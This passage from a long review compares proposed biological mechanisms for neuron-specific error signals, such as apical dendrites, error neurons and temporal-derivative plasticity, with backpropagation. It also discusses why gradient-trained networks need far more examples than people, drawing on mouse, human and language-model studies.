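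| Predictive coding | Errors computed outside the network; separate phases | Matching feedback weights and paired error neurons | 15 layers on Tiny ImageNet (Qi and colleagues) |
| Equilibrium propagation in Hopfield networks | A special circuit for errors | Symmetric weights and two phases | ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels |
| Equilibrium propagation in predictive coding networks | Errors computed outside the network | Matching feedback weights, error neurons and a signal for the direction of the nudge | Ten layers on full-size ImageNet: 13.23% top-5 error, against 12.20% (Kerjan and colleagues) |
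| Forward-forward | Error signals between layers, and so weight transport | Positive and negative examples | Language model with 124 million parameters: perplexity 258, against 28 (Wu and colleagues) |
| SOLO | Error signals between modules | Backpropagation inside modules, a copied readout and a target for each module | Language model with 2 billion parameters: accuracy within one point (Yin and colleagues) |
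| E-prop | Stored histories and the reverse pass through time | A learning signal for each neuron | Speech recognition and Atari games |

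## Error signals in real neurons

Most of the learning rules in the previous sections need a teaching signal that differs from neuron to neuron, which neuroscientists call a vectorized instructive signal. The brain might carry this signal in apical dendrites, in separate error neurons or in changes in a neuron's own activity. These three proposals were mostly theoretical for years, but experiments in mice have now started to test them.

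### Errors in the apical dendrite

Sensory input reaches a pyramidal neuron mainly through the basal dendrites, while feedback arrives mainly at the far end of the apical dendrite, where weak input has little effect on firing. According to *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), strong input there can trigger a calcium spike, a rise in voltage that lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds and can make the neuron fire a burst of ordinary spikes. A neuron could therefore keep a teaching signal in a different place from its response to sensory input, which would solve the problem of delivering an error without disturbing the forward activity.

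In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) built a network on this principle to classify handwritten digits. Its 500 hidden neurons each had a basal compartment for the image, an apical compartment for feedback, and a cell body. The network first received the image alone, then the image with a current that pushed the output neurons toward the right answer. At the end of each period, the model converted a hidden neuron's average apical voltage into a number representing a calcium spike. The difference between the two numbers was the neuron's error signal. The network learned to classify digits better than one without a hidden layer, even though its feedback connections were random. But the method still needed two separate periods, and each synapse had to store the first number until the second arrived.

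Another group of models, which includes the 2018 "microcircuit" model of João Sacramento and colleagues, uses local inhibition to do the subtraction. Inhibitory neurons learn to cancel the feedback that normally reaches the apical dendrite, so any voltage left over must come from something unexpected. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, give the dendrite's state as

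d = feedback excitation − local inhibition

In the two-weight network from the earlier sections, the output is 1 and the target is 2. With a feedback strength of 2, the dendrite receives 2 × 1 = 2 units of excitation, and the inhibition learns to supply 2 units, which leaves zero. If a teaching input then moves the output to 2, the excitation rises to 4. The inhibition has not learned to match this increase and stays at 2, so d becomes 2. Multiplying d by the input of 1 gives a change in w₁ of 2η, the same change as backpropagation gives.

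The cancellation has to be accurate. When Galloni and colleagues fixed the synapses onto these inhibitory neurons at random strengths, much of the ordinary feedback was not cancelled, so the weight changes no longer followed the gradient and the network classified digits poorly. The method worked with learned inhibition, even when the forward and feedback connections started with unrelated strengths and learned separately.

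A third version encodes the error in bursts, so that one axon can carry both the neuron's response and its error. In a model that Alexandre Payeur and colleagues published in 2021, feedback to the apical dendrite changes how often a neuron fires bursts instead of single spikes. Suppose a neuron produces ten events a second, eight single spikes and two bursts. If feedback raises the number of bursts to four, the neuron still produces ten events. Neurons that respond to events receive the same forward signal as before, while synapses that respond to bursts strengthen.

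### Separate error neurons

Guerguiev and colleagues turned to dendrites partly because they doubted that the brain has a separate pathway for errors. Like Whittington and Bogacz, they knew of no evidence in the cortex for the one-to-one pairs of neurons that such a pathway would need. They also saw a problem with using a baseline firing rate to represent negative errors. As errors shrink during learning, a little noise can push the firing to the wrong side of the baseline, which would weaken a synapse that should strengthen.

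Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) argue for error neurons anyway in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*. In many cortical areas and several species, researchers have found cells that respond when what an animal gets differs from what it expects. Many of these cells are pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3, near the surface of the cortex. In the model, these neurons carry errors from area to area, and deeper pyramidal neurons in layer 5 represent the stimulus. Each error neuron multiplies the errors it receives by the slope of the local representation neurons' response, as backpropagation requires, and passes the result to those neurons.

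The model works even though the connections between representation neurons and error neurons are noisy and only roughly one-to-one, and the two groups can differ in size. In one test, adding representation neurons always improved performance, while adding error neurons helped only if there were already enough representation neurons.

Max and colleagues then compared the error-neuron model with two models that compute errors in dendrites, including Sacramento's. Each network had to copy the behaviour of a randomly wired network with the same number of areas, up to five. The error-neuron model performed as well as an ordinary network trained with backpropagation, while the dendritic models did worse once errors had to cross more than two areas. Imperfect inhibition was the cause in at least one of them. A dendritic model has to repeat the subtraction in every area, so mistakes accumulate, whereas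 error neurons compute the error once and pass it on.

This is evidence for error neurons, but the test had limits. With five areas, even the ordinary network did not fully solve the task, and training only its last three areas worked about as well, so we can learn little about the earliest areas from that case. The feedback weights were noisy copies of the forward ones, because simulating a rule that learns them would have taken too much computation. The error neurons could also send negative signals, which real neurons cannot.

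The model also had the weakness that Guerguiev and colleagues predicted. Large random differences between representation neurons did little harm to learning, but even small differences between error neurons prevented it. Learning failed because shifts in the error neurons' baselines gave some errors the wrong sign.

### Errors as changes in activity

Randall O'Reilly's group proposes that learning from errors doesn't require special compartments or special cells, because synapses can respond to the difference between a prediction and the outcome that replaces it. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang, Flores and colleagues, 2026) uses the contrastive Hebbian rule from the previous section. The prediction and the outcome are the rule's two phases, and each lasts about 100 milliseconds.

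The error is represented by a change in firing rates over time, not by the rate of any one neuron, so a recording made at a single moment would not reveal it. Connections that run in both directions spread this change through the network, which is how a neuron far from the outcome would get its own error signal.

The proposals make different predictions:

| Location of the error | Result that would support it |
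|---|---|
| Apical dendrite | Neurons with opposite effects on a task receive opposite dendritic signals, which the activity of their cell bodies doesn't explain |
| Apical dendrite, burst version | Feedback changes the proportion of bursts but not the number of firing events |
| Error neurons | Certain cells fire less as learning proceeds, and blocking their output to representation neurons stops learning |
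| Change over time | The order of low and high activity determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens, and steady activity does neither |

Some of these results could occur together. In one version of the model by Max and colleagues, error neurons send their output to the apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons, so an error signal found in a dendrite could have been computed there or received from another cell. To find out which, an experimenter could silence the connections from the upper layers to layer 5.

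### Prospective configuration

In predictive coding and related methods, hidden neurons change their activity before any synapse changes. Most researchers had tried to keep this shift in activity small so that learning stayed close to backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that the shift is useful. In what they call prospective configuration, the network first settles into the activity that would have produced the correct output, and the synapses then change to make that activity more likely next time.

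They illustrate this with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an ear injury and hears nothing, but it still smells the salmon. It should lower its expectation of the sound without lowering its expectation of the smell.

In a small example network, one input neuron drives one hidden neuron, which drives two outputs, sound and smell. All three weights are 1, so an input of 1 makes both outputs 1. The target is 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation sends an error of −1 to the hidden neuron and lowers the weight into it, which also reduces the smell output, even though that output was already correct.

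In a predictive coding network, the hidden neuron first settles at 2/3. The sound output now has an error of −2/3, but the smell output also has an error, of +1/3, because the hidden neuron has become less active. The weight to the smell output therefore rises, making up for most of the fall in the weight they share. The learning rates in this comparison are 0.1 for backpropagation and 0.25 for predictive coding, so that the expected sound falls equally:

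| | Before | Backpropagation | Prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight | 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Weight to sound | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Weight to smell | 1 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Expected sound | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Expected smell | 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Song and colleagues found a similar advantage in larger simulations, in which each method used its own best learning rate. Predictive coding networks learned faster than ordinary ones when they had to update after every example, when they had few examples, and when the correct answers kept changing. In a 15-layer network, test errors also fell faster than with backpropagation. These results are more favourable than Rosenbaum's on CIFAR-10, so the advantage probably depends a good deal on the network's design and how it settles.

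The researchers also compared both methods with data from people. In one experiment, participants moved a stick toward a target while a force pushed it off course. They learned to expect a push in one direction when the background was blue and in the opposite direction when it was red. Later, some of them felt the "blue" push on a red background, which changed their responses on blue trials. In the simulation, prospective configuration reproduced this because the push activated a hidden neuron that represented the blue context, and that neuron's synapses then changed. Backpropagation did not change those synapses because the neuron had been inactive when the network made its prediction.

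The other experiment used brain scans of people choosing between two options. When one became more likely to bring a reward, the other became less likely to. After an unrewarded choice, activity that tracks expected reward went up if the person switched to the other option, as if the failure of one had raised the value of the other. A network with a single hidden neuron learned this relationship between the options when trained with predictive coding, but not when trained with backpropagation.

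These comparisons show that prospective configuration can account for people inferring a hidden cause from feedback, but they are weaker evidence about how neurons do it. More abstract statistical models had already explained the same data. The smallest networks also had a structure that matched the task, although larger, more general ones reproduced the stick-moving results too. Neither experiment recorded whether neural activity changed before synapses did.

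Some recordings suggest that the teaching signal strongly affects activity. Max and colleagues cite a recent analysis by Aceituno and colleagues in which the activity of layer 5 neurons during learning fitted a strong influence from targets better than a weak one. In the model Max and colleagues propose, a single setting controls how strongly errors affect the representation neurons, so the model can behave like backpropagation at one extreme and more like prospective configuration at the other.

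### Opposite signals in neighbouring neurons

Researchers struggled to find neuron-specific teaching signals because they rarely know what a given neuron should do. When a mouse is learning to run a maze, nobody can say whether a particular cortical neuron should become more or less active. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by choosing how each neuron would affect the outcome. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, but the figures below come from the January 2025 preprint.

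The team recorded from layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain, in six mice. They picked eight or ten neurons with clear signals in each mouse and divided them at random into two equal groups, called P+ and P−. A computer subtracted the average activity of the P− group from that of the P+ group and used the result to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in P+ neurons turned the pattern toward a target angle, and activity in P− neurons turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water.

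The researchers set the difficulty so that a mouse would succeed in about half the trials with its normal brain activity. Accuracy averaged 63% over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. The P+ neurons stayed about as active as before, while the P− neurons became less active. The two groups lay side by side in the same patch of cortex, so the mice could not have succeeded by making the whole patch more or less active.

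Throughout training, the team used a microscope to record a fluorescent calcium signal at two points on each neuron's apical trunk. One point was near the cell body and served as a measure of its activity, and the other was just below the tuft of branches where feedback arrives. The two points were nearly always active together, so the raw dendritic signal mostly repeated the cell body's activity. To remove this shared activity, the team fitted a straight line predicting the size of each dendritic event from the size of the matching event near the cell body. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted sizes. It is positive when the dendrite responds more strongly than predicted and negative when it responds more weakly.

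The researchers then divided the task into two-second windows in which the pattern was moving either toward the target or away from it. A single signal broadcast to all neurons would have changed the residuals of both groups in the same direction. Instead, they changed in opposite directions. The average residuals, in standard deviations, were:

| | P+ neurons | P− neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Error falling | 0.005 | −0.14 |
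| Error rising | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The pattern appeared in all six mice, and it also held among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of window. The P+ neurons' own activity reduced the error, so without this control, the result might have reflected only how active each neuron was.

The differences were small, about 0.15 standard deviations. A decoder that used the residuals of all the recorded neurons in the last two seconds of a trial was right only 57% of the time when predicting whether the trial would succeed, compared with 49% for shuffled data. Calcium imaging at about 15 frames a second is a blurred measure of dendritic voltage, so the real signals may be stronger.

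To test whether the dendritic signals matter, the team used light to activate inhibitory neurons in the top layer of the cortex, which suppress apical dendrites. In these mice the difference between P+ and P− residuals disappeared, and accuracy stayed close to chance, at 51% in the early sessions and 56% in the later ones.

This is good evidence that the task requires something in the affected circuit, but not that it requires the error signal specifically. The light also reduced the rate of calcium events near the cell bodies by about 79%. The researchers compensated by setting the difficulty separately for these conditions, but the drop could still have made the neurons harder to control. The light was on whenever the mice performed the task, so the experiment can't show whether they failed to learn or failed to use what they had learned.

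### What the dendritic signals may be doing

The signals followed the change in error rather than the error itself. Backpropagation would give P+ neurons a positive signal whenever the pattern was short of the target, even if it was moving away. The recorded residuals were higher in P+ neurons while the pattern was approaching the target and lower while it was moving away. That looks more like credit for recent improvement than a correction for the remaining error. Francioni and colleagues suggest that the data might also fit target propagation, in which feedback gives each neuron a desired level of activity.

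The source of the signals is also unknown. They could come from higher cortical areas, from chemicals such as dopamine, or from excitation and inhibition within the same patch of cortex. Neurons outside both groups showed the same pattern if their activity was correlated with that of P+ or P− neurons. Credit may extend to neurons that help indirectly, or neurons that tend to be active together may share some of their dendritic input.

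The experiment also did not measure synapses. The signals predicted how the neurons' overall activity changed during learning, as a teaching signal should. But they might still have helped control the pattern from moment to moment, while synapses changed for other reasons. The researchers do not rule this out.

Even if the dendritic signals do drive learning, the study does not demonstrate backpropagation through several areas. The P+ and P− neurons controlled the display directly, so they correspond to an output layer. An output neuron needs its own error, but that error doesn't have to pass back through other neurons' connections. Passing it back is the difficult part of the credit assignment problem. The result is still strong evidence against the view that the cortex learns only from a broadcast reward. Mark Harnett, who led the team, called it "the first biological evidence" of neuron-specific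 instructive learning in the cortex.

The evidence for error neurons is at a similar stage. *Change detection in the primate auditory cortex* (2023) describes error signals in marmosets that pass from a higher auditory area back to lower ones when a sequence of tones changes unexpectedly. This comes closer to showing an error passing between areas, but according to the paper, whether these signals change synapses in the lower areas still needs to be tested.

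### Rising and falling activity in brain slices

Jang and colleagues tested the third proposal by measuring synapses directly. In slices of mouse hippocampus, they stimulated the incoming fibres while injecting current into the receiving neuron. Each stimulation lasted 200 milliseconds. In each half, the fibres received either 25 or 50 pulses per second, and the neuron received a matching low or high current. They then tracked the strength of the synapses for at least half an hour.

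The contrastive Hebbian rule subtracts the product of the two neurons' activities in the first half from the product in the second half. If low activity counts as 1 and high activity as 2 for both neurons, a rise gives 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, a fall gives −3, and steady activity gives zero. A simple Hebbian rule would instead add the two products, so it would predict the same change for a rise and a fall, and the greatest strengthening for steady high activity.

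| First half, second half | Change over time | Simple Hebbian rule | Measured strength (baseline = 1) | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high | +3 | 5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High, low | −3 | 5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| Low, low | 0 | 2 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High, high | 0 | 8 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The ± figures are standard errors. The contrast between the first two rows is the strongest result, because the same stimulation in a different order had opposite effects. The gap of 0.69 is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Steady high activity appeared to have less effect than rising activity, but that gap of 0.33 is only about twice its standard error and needs to be tested in a larger sample.

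Jang and colleagues also note that the receiving neurons often fired more slowly than intended. The steady high condition may therefore have produced less activity than the Hebbian prediction is based on. The sending and receiving neurons also always changed together, so the experiment can't show whether a change in only one would be enough.

The paper describes the result as critical support for the idea that the neocortex learns by backpropagation. That claim goes well beyond the evidence. The slices came from mice 16 to 18 days old, whose synapses were still developing, and synapses' responses to activity can change with age. The slices also came from the hippocampus, whose circuits differ from those of the neocortex. O'Reilly's group has proposed that the same kind of learning takes place in both, but the experiment tested only the hippocampus.

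The activity was also artificial. The theory requires that, in a living cortex, an outcome repeatedly replaces a prediction after about a tenth of a second, and that the difference between them spreads through many areas. In the slices, the experimenters chose two levels of stimulation, which did not represent a prediction, an outcome or an error. The study therefore supports one component of the theory, a synapse that can respond to a change in activity within 200 milliseconds. Such a synapse would also be useful to equilibrium propagation and other methods that compare two states of a network.

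### Inferring a learning rule from recordings

Another approach is to train artificial networks with different learning rules and check which rule produces activity most like the brain's. In *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025) trained recurrent networks with either backpropagation through time or the trace-based rule e-prop, using tasks that monkeys had performed in two earlier experiments. They then compared the networks' activity with recordings from the monkeys' brains.

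The main measure was the Procrustes distance, which treats a network's activity as a cloud of points, one for each moment of each trial, with one dimension per neuron. The method rotates this cloud to match the cloud from the brain as closely as possible, then measures how far apart they remain. A smaller distance means that the activity of the two systems has a more similar structure, even if no single artificial neuron matches a real one.

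Networks trained with e-prop and with backpropagation through time matched the brain about equally well when they were equally accurate. A network's design and starting weights could affect the match more than the learning rule did. Being local therefore did not make e-prop's match worse, which removes one possible argument for backpropagation through time. But a good match is also weak evidence of which rule produced it.

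In October 2026, Lin and colleagues reported a difference between recurrent networks trained with backpropagation through time and those trained with their nonlinear version of direct feedback alignment. They used one of the same tasks, in which monkeys made decisions that depended on context. Among highly accurate networks, those trained with feedback alignment were consistently closer to recordings from the prefrontal cortex. The comparison averaged only three runs of each method on a single dataset. Given how much starting weights mattered in the earlier study, the difference may not hold more widely.

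Liu and colleagues say they did not set out to identify the brain's actual learning rule, which is especially hard to do with recordings from animals that have already learned the task. Differences between rules should be clearer during learning. Some researchers are instead trying to infer rules from changes in neural activity.

The brain-computer interface allows a more direct test because the experimenter can choose which neurons control the display and follow them from the first day. An extension of the experiment could examine neurons that affect the display only through other neurons. Backpropagation predicts that such a neuron will receive an error signal of the same sign as the P+ cells if it excites them, and of the opposite sign if it mainly inhibits them. Changing which cells count as P+ and P− should then reverse the neuron's error signal, even though its connections have stayed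 the same.

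## Why gradient training needs many examples

A neuron-specific error signal shows which way a synapse should change, but it doesn't guarantee fast learning. Deep networks receive exact error signals and usually still need many examples, for two reasons. Gradient descent takes small steps, so a network may have to see the same example many times. A single example also fits many concepts, and a learner can choose between them only by using a prior (what it assumes or knows before it sees the example).

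### Small steps

In the single-weight network from the opening section, a learning rate of 0.05 closed 40% of the gap between the output and the target in one step. A learning rate of 0.00125 would have closed 1%. If each exposure closes 1% of the remaining error, the fraction left after n exposures is

0.99ⁿ

If each exposure to an example removes 1% of the remaining error, halving the error takes 69 exposures, and removing 99% of it takes about 458. If each exposure removed half of the remaining error, seven would be enough to remove 99%.

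Larger steps are a limited remedy because a network uses the same weights for many answers, so a large step toward one disturbs others. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small language models on biographies of invented people and found that the models learned the facts best at an intermediate learning rate. Each update averaged the gradient over 32,768 tokens. Any one fact supplied only a few of these, and the rest acted largely as noise in learning that fact. When Lu and Zhang made the gradients noisier by using 4-bit arithmetic, the models needed roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as many exposures, and raising the learning rate did not make up the difference.

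Networks also forget part of what they have learned about a fact before they see it again. According to *Facts in Stats* (2025), a 2024 experiment with fictional facts found that knowledge builds up through many tiny updates, which fade unless the training text repeats the fact. This forgetting can matter as much as the size of each update. If each exposure closes 1% of the remaining error and the network then loses 1% of what it has learned before the next one, the error levels off at about half its starting value, however often the fact appears.

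### One example fits many concepts

Suppose objects differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they are striped and whether they are large, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of object. If a new word could refer to any set of these kinds, it would have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible meanings. One labelled object rules out half of these meanings, but half of the remaining ones include any other given kind of object and half exclude it. The learner therefore can't tell whether the word applies to any other kind, and a larger gradient step wouldn't help.

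A learner who assumes that the word depends on a single feature has only 20 meanings to consider. One example leaves ten, nine of them wrong. After four more random examples, fewer than one wrong meaning remains on average. If shape is one of the ten features, a learner who assumes that such words refer to shape needs just one example.

Bayes' rule expresses the same idea:

P(concept | example) ∝ P(concept) × P(example | concept)

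The first term on the right is the prior, and the second measures how well the concept fits the example. When many concepts fit equally well, their ranking depends only on the prior.

A network's priors come from its design and its starting weights. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) showed how much the starting weights can matter. They trained language models with 360 million parameters on two copies of English that used separate tokens, so the models had no initial sign that a word in one copy matched the same word in the other. They also planted invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", and measured how much an exposure to a fact in one copy helped a model answer questions in the other. A score of 100% would mean it helped as much as an exposure in the same copy.

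The score was −2.6%, or essentially no help. It rose to 78.6% when matching tokens started with identical weights. The learning rule was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the network's initial weights.

### How quickly people learn words and objects

In 1978 Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett taught preschool children an unfamiliar colour word, "chromium", by asking them to fetch the chromium tray and not another tray whose colour they could already name. Many of the children still remembered something about the word a week or so later. Psychologists call this quick initial learning fast mapping. The understanding is often only partial, and learning a word's full meaning can take much longer.

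*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with a convolutional network. Each child saw six pairs of new objects, and the experimenter named the category for one, three or all six pairs. The child then had to pick out members of the category from 12 new objects. The network went through the same kinds of pairs 200 times during training.

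With one named pair and objects that were easy to compare, children scored 100% on categories defined by shape, while the network scored 53%, close to chance. On categories defined by size, the children scored 69% and the network 91%. When the objects were harder to compare, children scored only 48% on size even with all six pairs named, while the network scored 100%. The scores are not exactly comparable, because the children's score counted only the category members they found, while the network's counted every image. But the pattern would be expected if children have a strong prior that object names refer to shape, since such a prior would help them learn shape categories quickly and make size categories harder to learn.

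Adults also learn new objects quickly. In *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people images of two unfamiliar 3D objects at random sizes, angles and positions, each for about a fifth of a second, and told them after each answer whether they were right. The participants needed only about six images to get close to their best accuracy.

Lee and DiCarlo also tested 1,932 models that combined fixed visual features, mostly from deep networks, with a simple rule for learning to tell the two objects apart. Some predicted human learning surprisingly well, but all differed reliably from people, particularly after very few examples. Good visual features therefore account for much of this ability, but apparently not all of it.

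### The Omniglot challenge

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released Omniglot, the best-known test of one-shot learning. It contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the original classification task, the learner sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and must find the same character among 20 drawings from the same alphabet. Models first train on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets.

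Their own model, Bayesian program learning, treats a character as a small program that draws it from strokes, which are built from simpler parts. The model learns from the 30 training alphabets which strokes and combinations are common, and uses this as a prior to infer how someone might have drawn a new character. It therefore starts with much built-in knowledge about drawing, and it trains on recordings of pen movements as well as images.

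In a later review, *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) reported that people made errors on 4.5% of trials, the program model on 3.3% and a simple convolutional network on 13.5%. The human figure is an upper limit, because participants answered quickly and had no incentive to do well. The researchers also tested models trained on only five alphabets, which they consider closer to a person's experience.

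The network scores from 2015 are now largely out of date. In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, Polis and Ilin (2021) trained a network to compare two images part by part, and it made fewer errors than people or the program model.

| Learner | Error after 30 alphabets | Error after five alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | At most 4.5% | Not applicable |
| Bayesian program learning, 2015 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
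| Simple convolutional network, 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Siamese network, 2015, with extra altered images | 8.0% | Not tested |
| Prototypical network, 2019 test | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21.0% |
| The same network, matching all 20 characters together | 0% | 18.6% |
| The same, with rotated characters added to training | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The perfect score relied on knowing that each of the 20 test drawings belonged to a different character, so it is not fair to compare it with the program model's score. The network also did much worse when it trained on only five alphabets, unless it was also given rotated copies of the characters. These copies served as new characters, which gave the network more practice at telling characters apart.

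By 2022, researchers had nearly solved the easier, more common versions of the Omniglot task, and Sun, Tu and Guyon wrote in *OmniPrint* (2022) that Omniglot could do little more to advance the field. It remains useful as a small test for other questions. For example, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) used it to check whether a transformer trained on random numbers could apply the same matching procedure to handwriting.

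Besides classification, the five original tasks included drawing new examples of a character and inventing characters that would fit an alphabet. Judges trying to tell the program model's new examples from human drawings were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In 2019 Lake and colleagues found that nobody had applied any other single model to all five tasks. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) reports that diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, came closer to human one-shot drawing than earlier networks but still fell short.

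### Exposures needed to store a fact

Researchers can count a language model's exposures to a fact directly by planting invented facts in its training text. Lu and Zhang inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text, with each person appearing between one and 256 times. The model, which had about 42 million parameters, rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. In the larger models that Gaber and colleagues trained, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was near chance with no exposures. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each equal gain took more exposures than the one before.

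In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much total information a model could store. Models stored about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one after 100 exposures. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.) These experiments filled models close to capacity, so they don't show how few exposures a model needs to learn a single fact.

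The number of exposures a fact needs also depends on the surrounding text, so it is not a fixed property of gradient descent. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless, the models' capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell 20-fold. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the drop to twofold, which shows that a simple cue about which text to learn from can make each exposure much more useful.

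After its main training, a model can learn a fact from fewer examples. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They either repeated a fact in two fixed formats or gave 24 varied examples, including restatements, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

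After repetition, the models could often reproduce a fact but not use it. The share of answers that contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question. Varied examples reduced this gap to 3 or 4 points, while more repetition did not consistently improve answers that required applying the fact. Repetition can reduce the error on one sentence almost to zero, but it provides no information about which other answers should change.

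### Words heard and tokens read

In the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million words by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading language models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens is trained on about 50,000 times as much language as that person takes in, and one trained on 100 trillion about 500,000 times as much. These are rough estimates, and the models also learn far more facts, languages and technical subjects than any one person.

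The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, offers a better comparison by limiting models to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. In the first round, the winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words on the competition's tests of grammar and language comprehension. Attempts to imitate children by moving gradually from simple to complex language mostly brought little benefit. In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation tended to score higher.

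These results suggest that much of the data used to train the largest models isn't needed to learn grammar. They don't show that a model could acquire an adult's general knowledge and reasoning from the same number of words. The competition also counts only the size of the training text, so a model can train on the same text many times.

### What people bring to a new task

Adults bring prior knowledge to unfamiliar tasks. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple platform game to remove the cues that players normally rely on. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, and made things with the same function look different. When they masked the main object cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20, and many players resorted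 to memorising moves.

A learning program with a built-in reward for exploring unfamiliar situations hardly got worse when similar changes removed the meaning of objects, because it had never used that knowledge, but it slowed down when things with the same function no longer looked alike. People still had some advantages in the redrawn game, since they could see edges, follow movement and expect objects to persist. The experiment is strong evidence that priors explain much of people's speed in ordinary games, but it can't show how fast a person would learn with no priors.

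Giving the network some experience first also makes the comparison fairer. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) taught people and six networks already trained on ImageNet to sort artificial 3D objects into three categories. The people and networks went through the same 36 training images six times, with a test on 51 new images after each pass.

| Learner | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
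|---|---|---|
| People | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Older convolutional networks | 92.3% | 74.6% |
| Newer networks | 96.3% | 83.1% |

By this measure, the networks learned at least as much as people from the same images. But people were about as accurate on new images as on the training images throughout, with an average gap of 0.002. The networks' gap ranged from 0.048 to 0.256, because they learned details of the training images before they learned what those images had in common.

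Huber and colleagues analysed only seven of their 12 participants, excluding those who started above chance or did not clearly improve, which favours people. They also used each network's best test score, which favours the networks because some got worse toward the end. Lee and DiCarlo's result was less favourable to models. This may be partly because their models kept their visual features fixed and saw each image only once, while Huber and colleagues retrained the networks over several passes.

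### Priors, repetition or the learning rule

On the discussion site LessWrong, Samuel Knoche argues that people need more than 30 hours to learn to drive, because their lessons follow about two decades of other learning. Patel accepts that earlier experience counts but doubts that it explains enough of the difference. Patel estimates that self-driving companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even including the teenager's 16 years of physical experience.

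Evolution is another possible source of priors. Patel objects that the human genome is only a few gigabytes, while the weights of a leading language model take up terabytes, so evolution can't have supplied anything like a trained model. This is a good argument against inherited knowledge of particular facts, but a useful prior can be very small. In the earlier example with ten features, the single assumption that words refer to shape made further examples unnecessary. Evolution could also have shaped what infants pay attention to and which outcomes they find rewarding, and Patel allows for something similar.

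Counting what people see and hear narrows the gap too. Patel estimates that all of a person's senses provide tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 100 billion, a model trained on 50 trillion tokens has had 500 times as much data as a person, rather than 250,000 times. But people who are born blind or deaf receive much less sensory data and are just as intelligent, so the amount of sensory data probably doesn't explain why human learning is efficient.

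The brain's size might help, because larger models need less data to reach the same loss. In a widely used formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, the loss is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If a model makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The model would still need about 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5 times less data at most, close to Patel's estimate of ten. That is far too small to explain the gap in words, although the formula comes from ordinary language models and may not hold for a system with as many connections as the brain.

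A third explanation is repeated use of the same data. Lake and colleagues noted in 2019 that game-playing programs typically received about 900 hours of experience on each Atari game, whereas people can learn a new game in minutes. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, had about two hours of play per game and beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 games. It reused old experience and planned ahead with a learned model of each game. Brains also replay past experience, so they may learn more from each event in a similar way.

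Replay provides more practice without adding new data. A program that plays 100 real games and millions of imagined ones still needs millions of games' worth of practice. A person replaying a memory pays less attention to the present, so replay takes time that could have gone to new experience. For an engineer short of data, replay is a real improvement in sample efficiency. For someone comparing a brain with a network, the total amount of practice also matters, and nobody knows how much useful practice the brain gets from replay.

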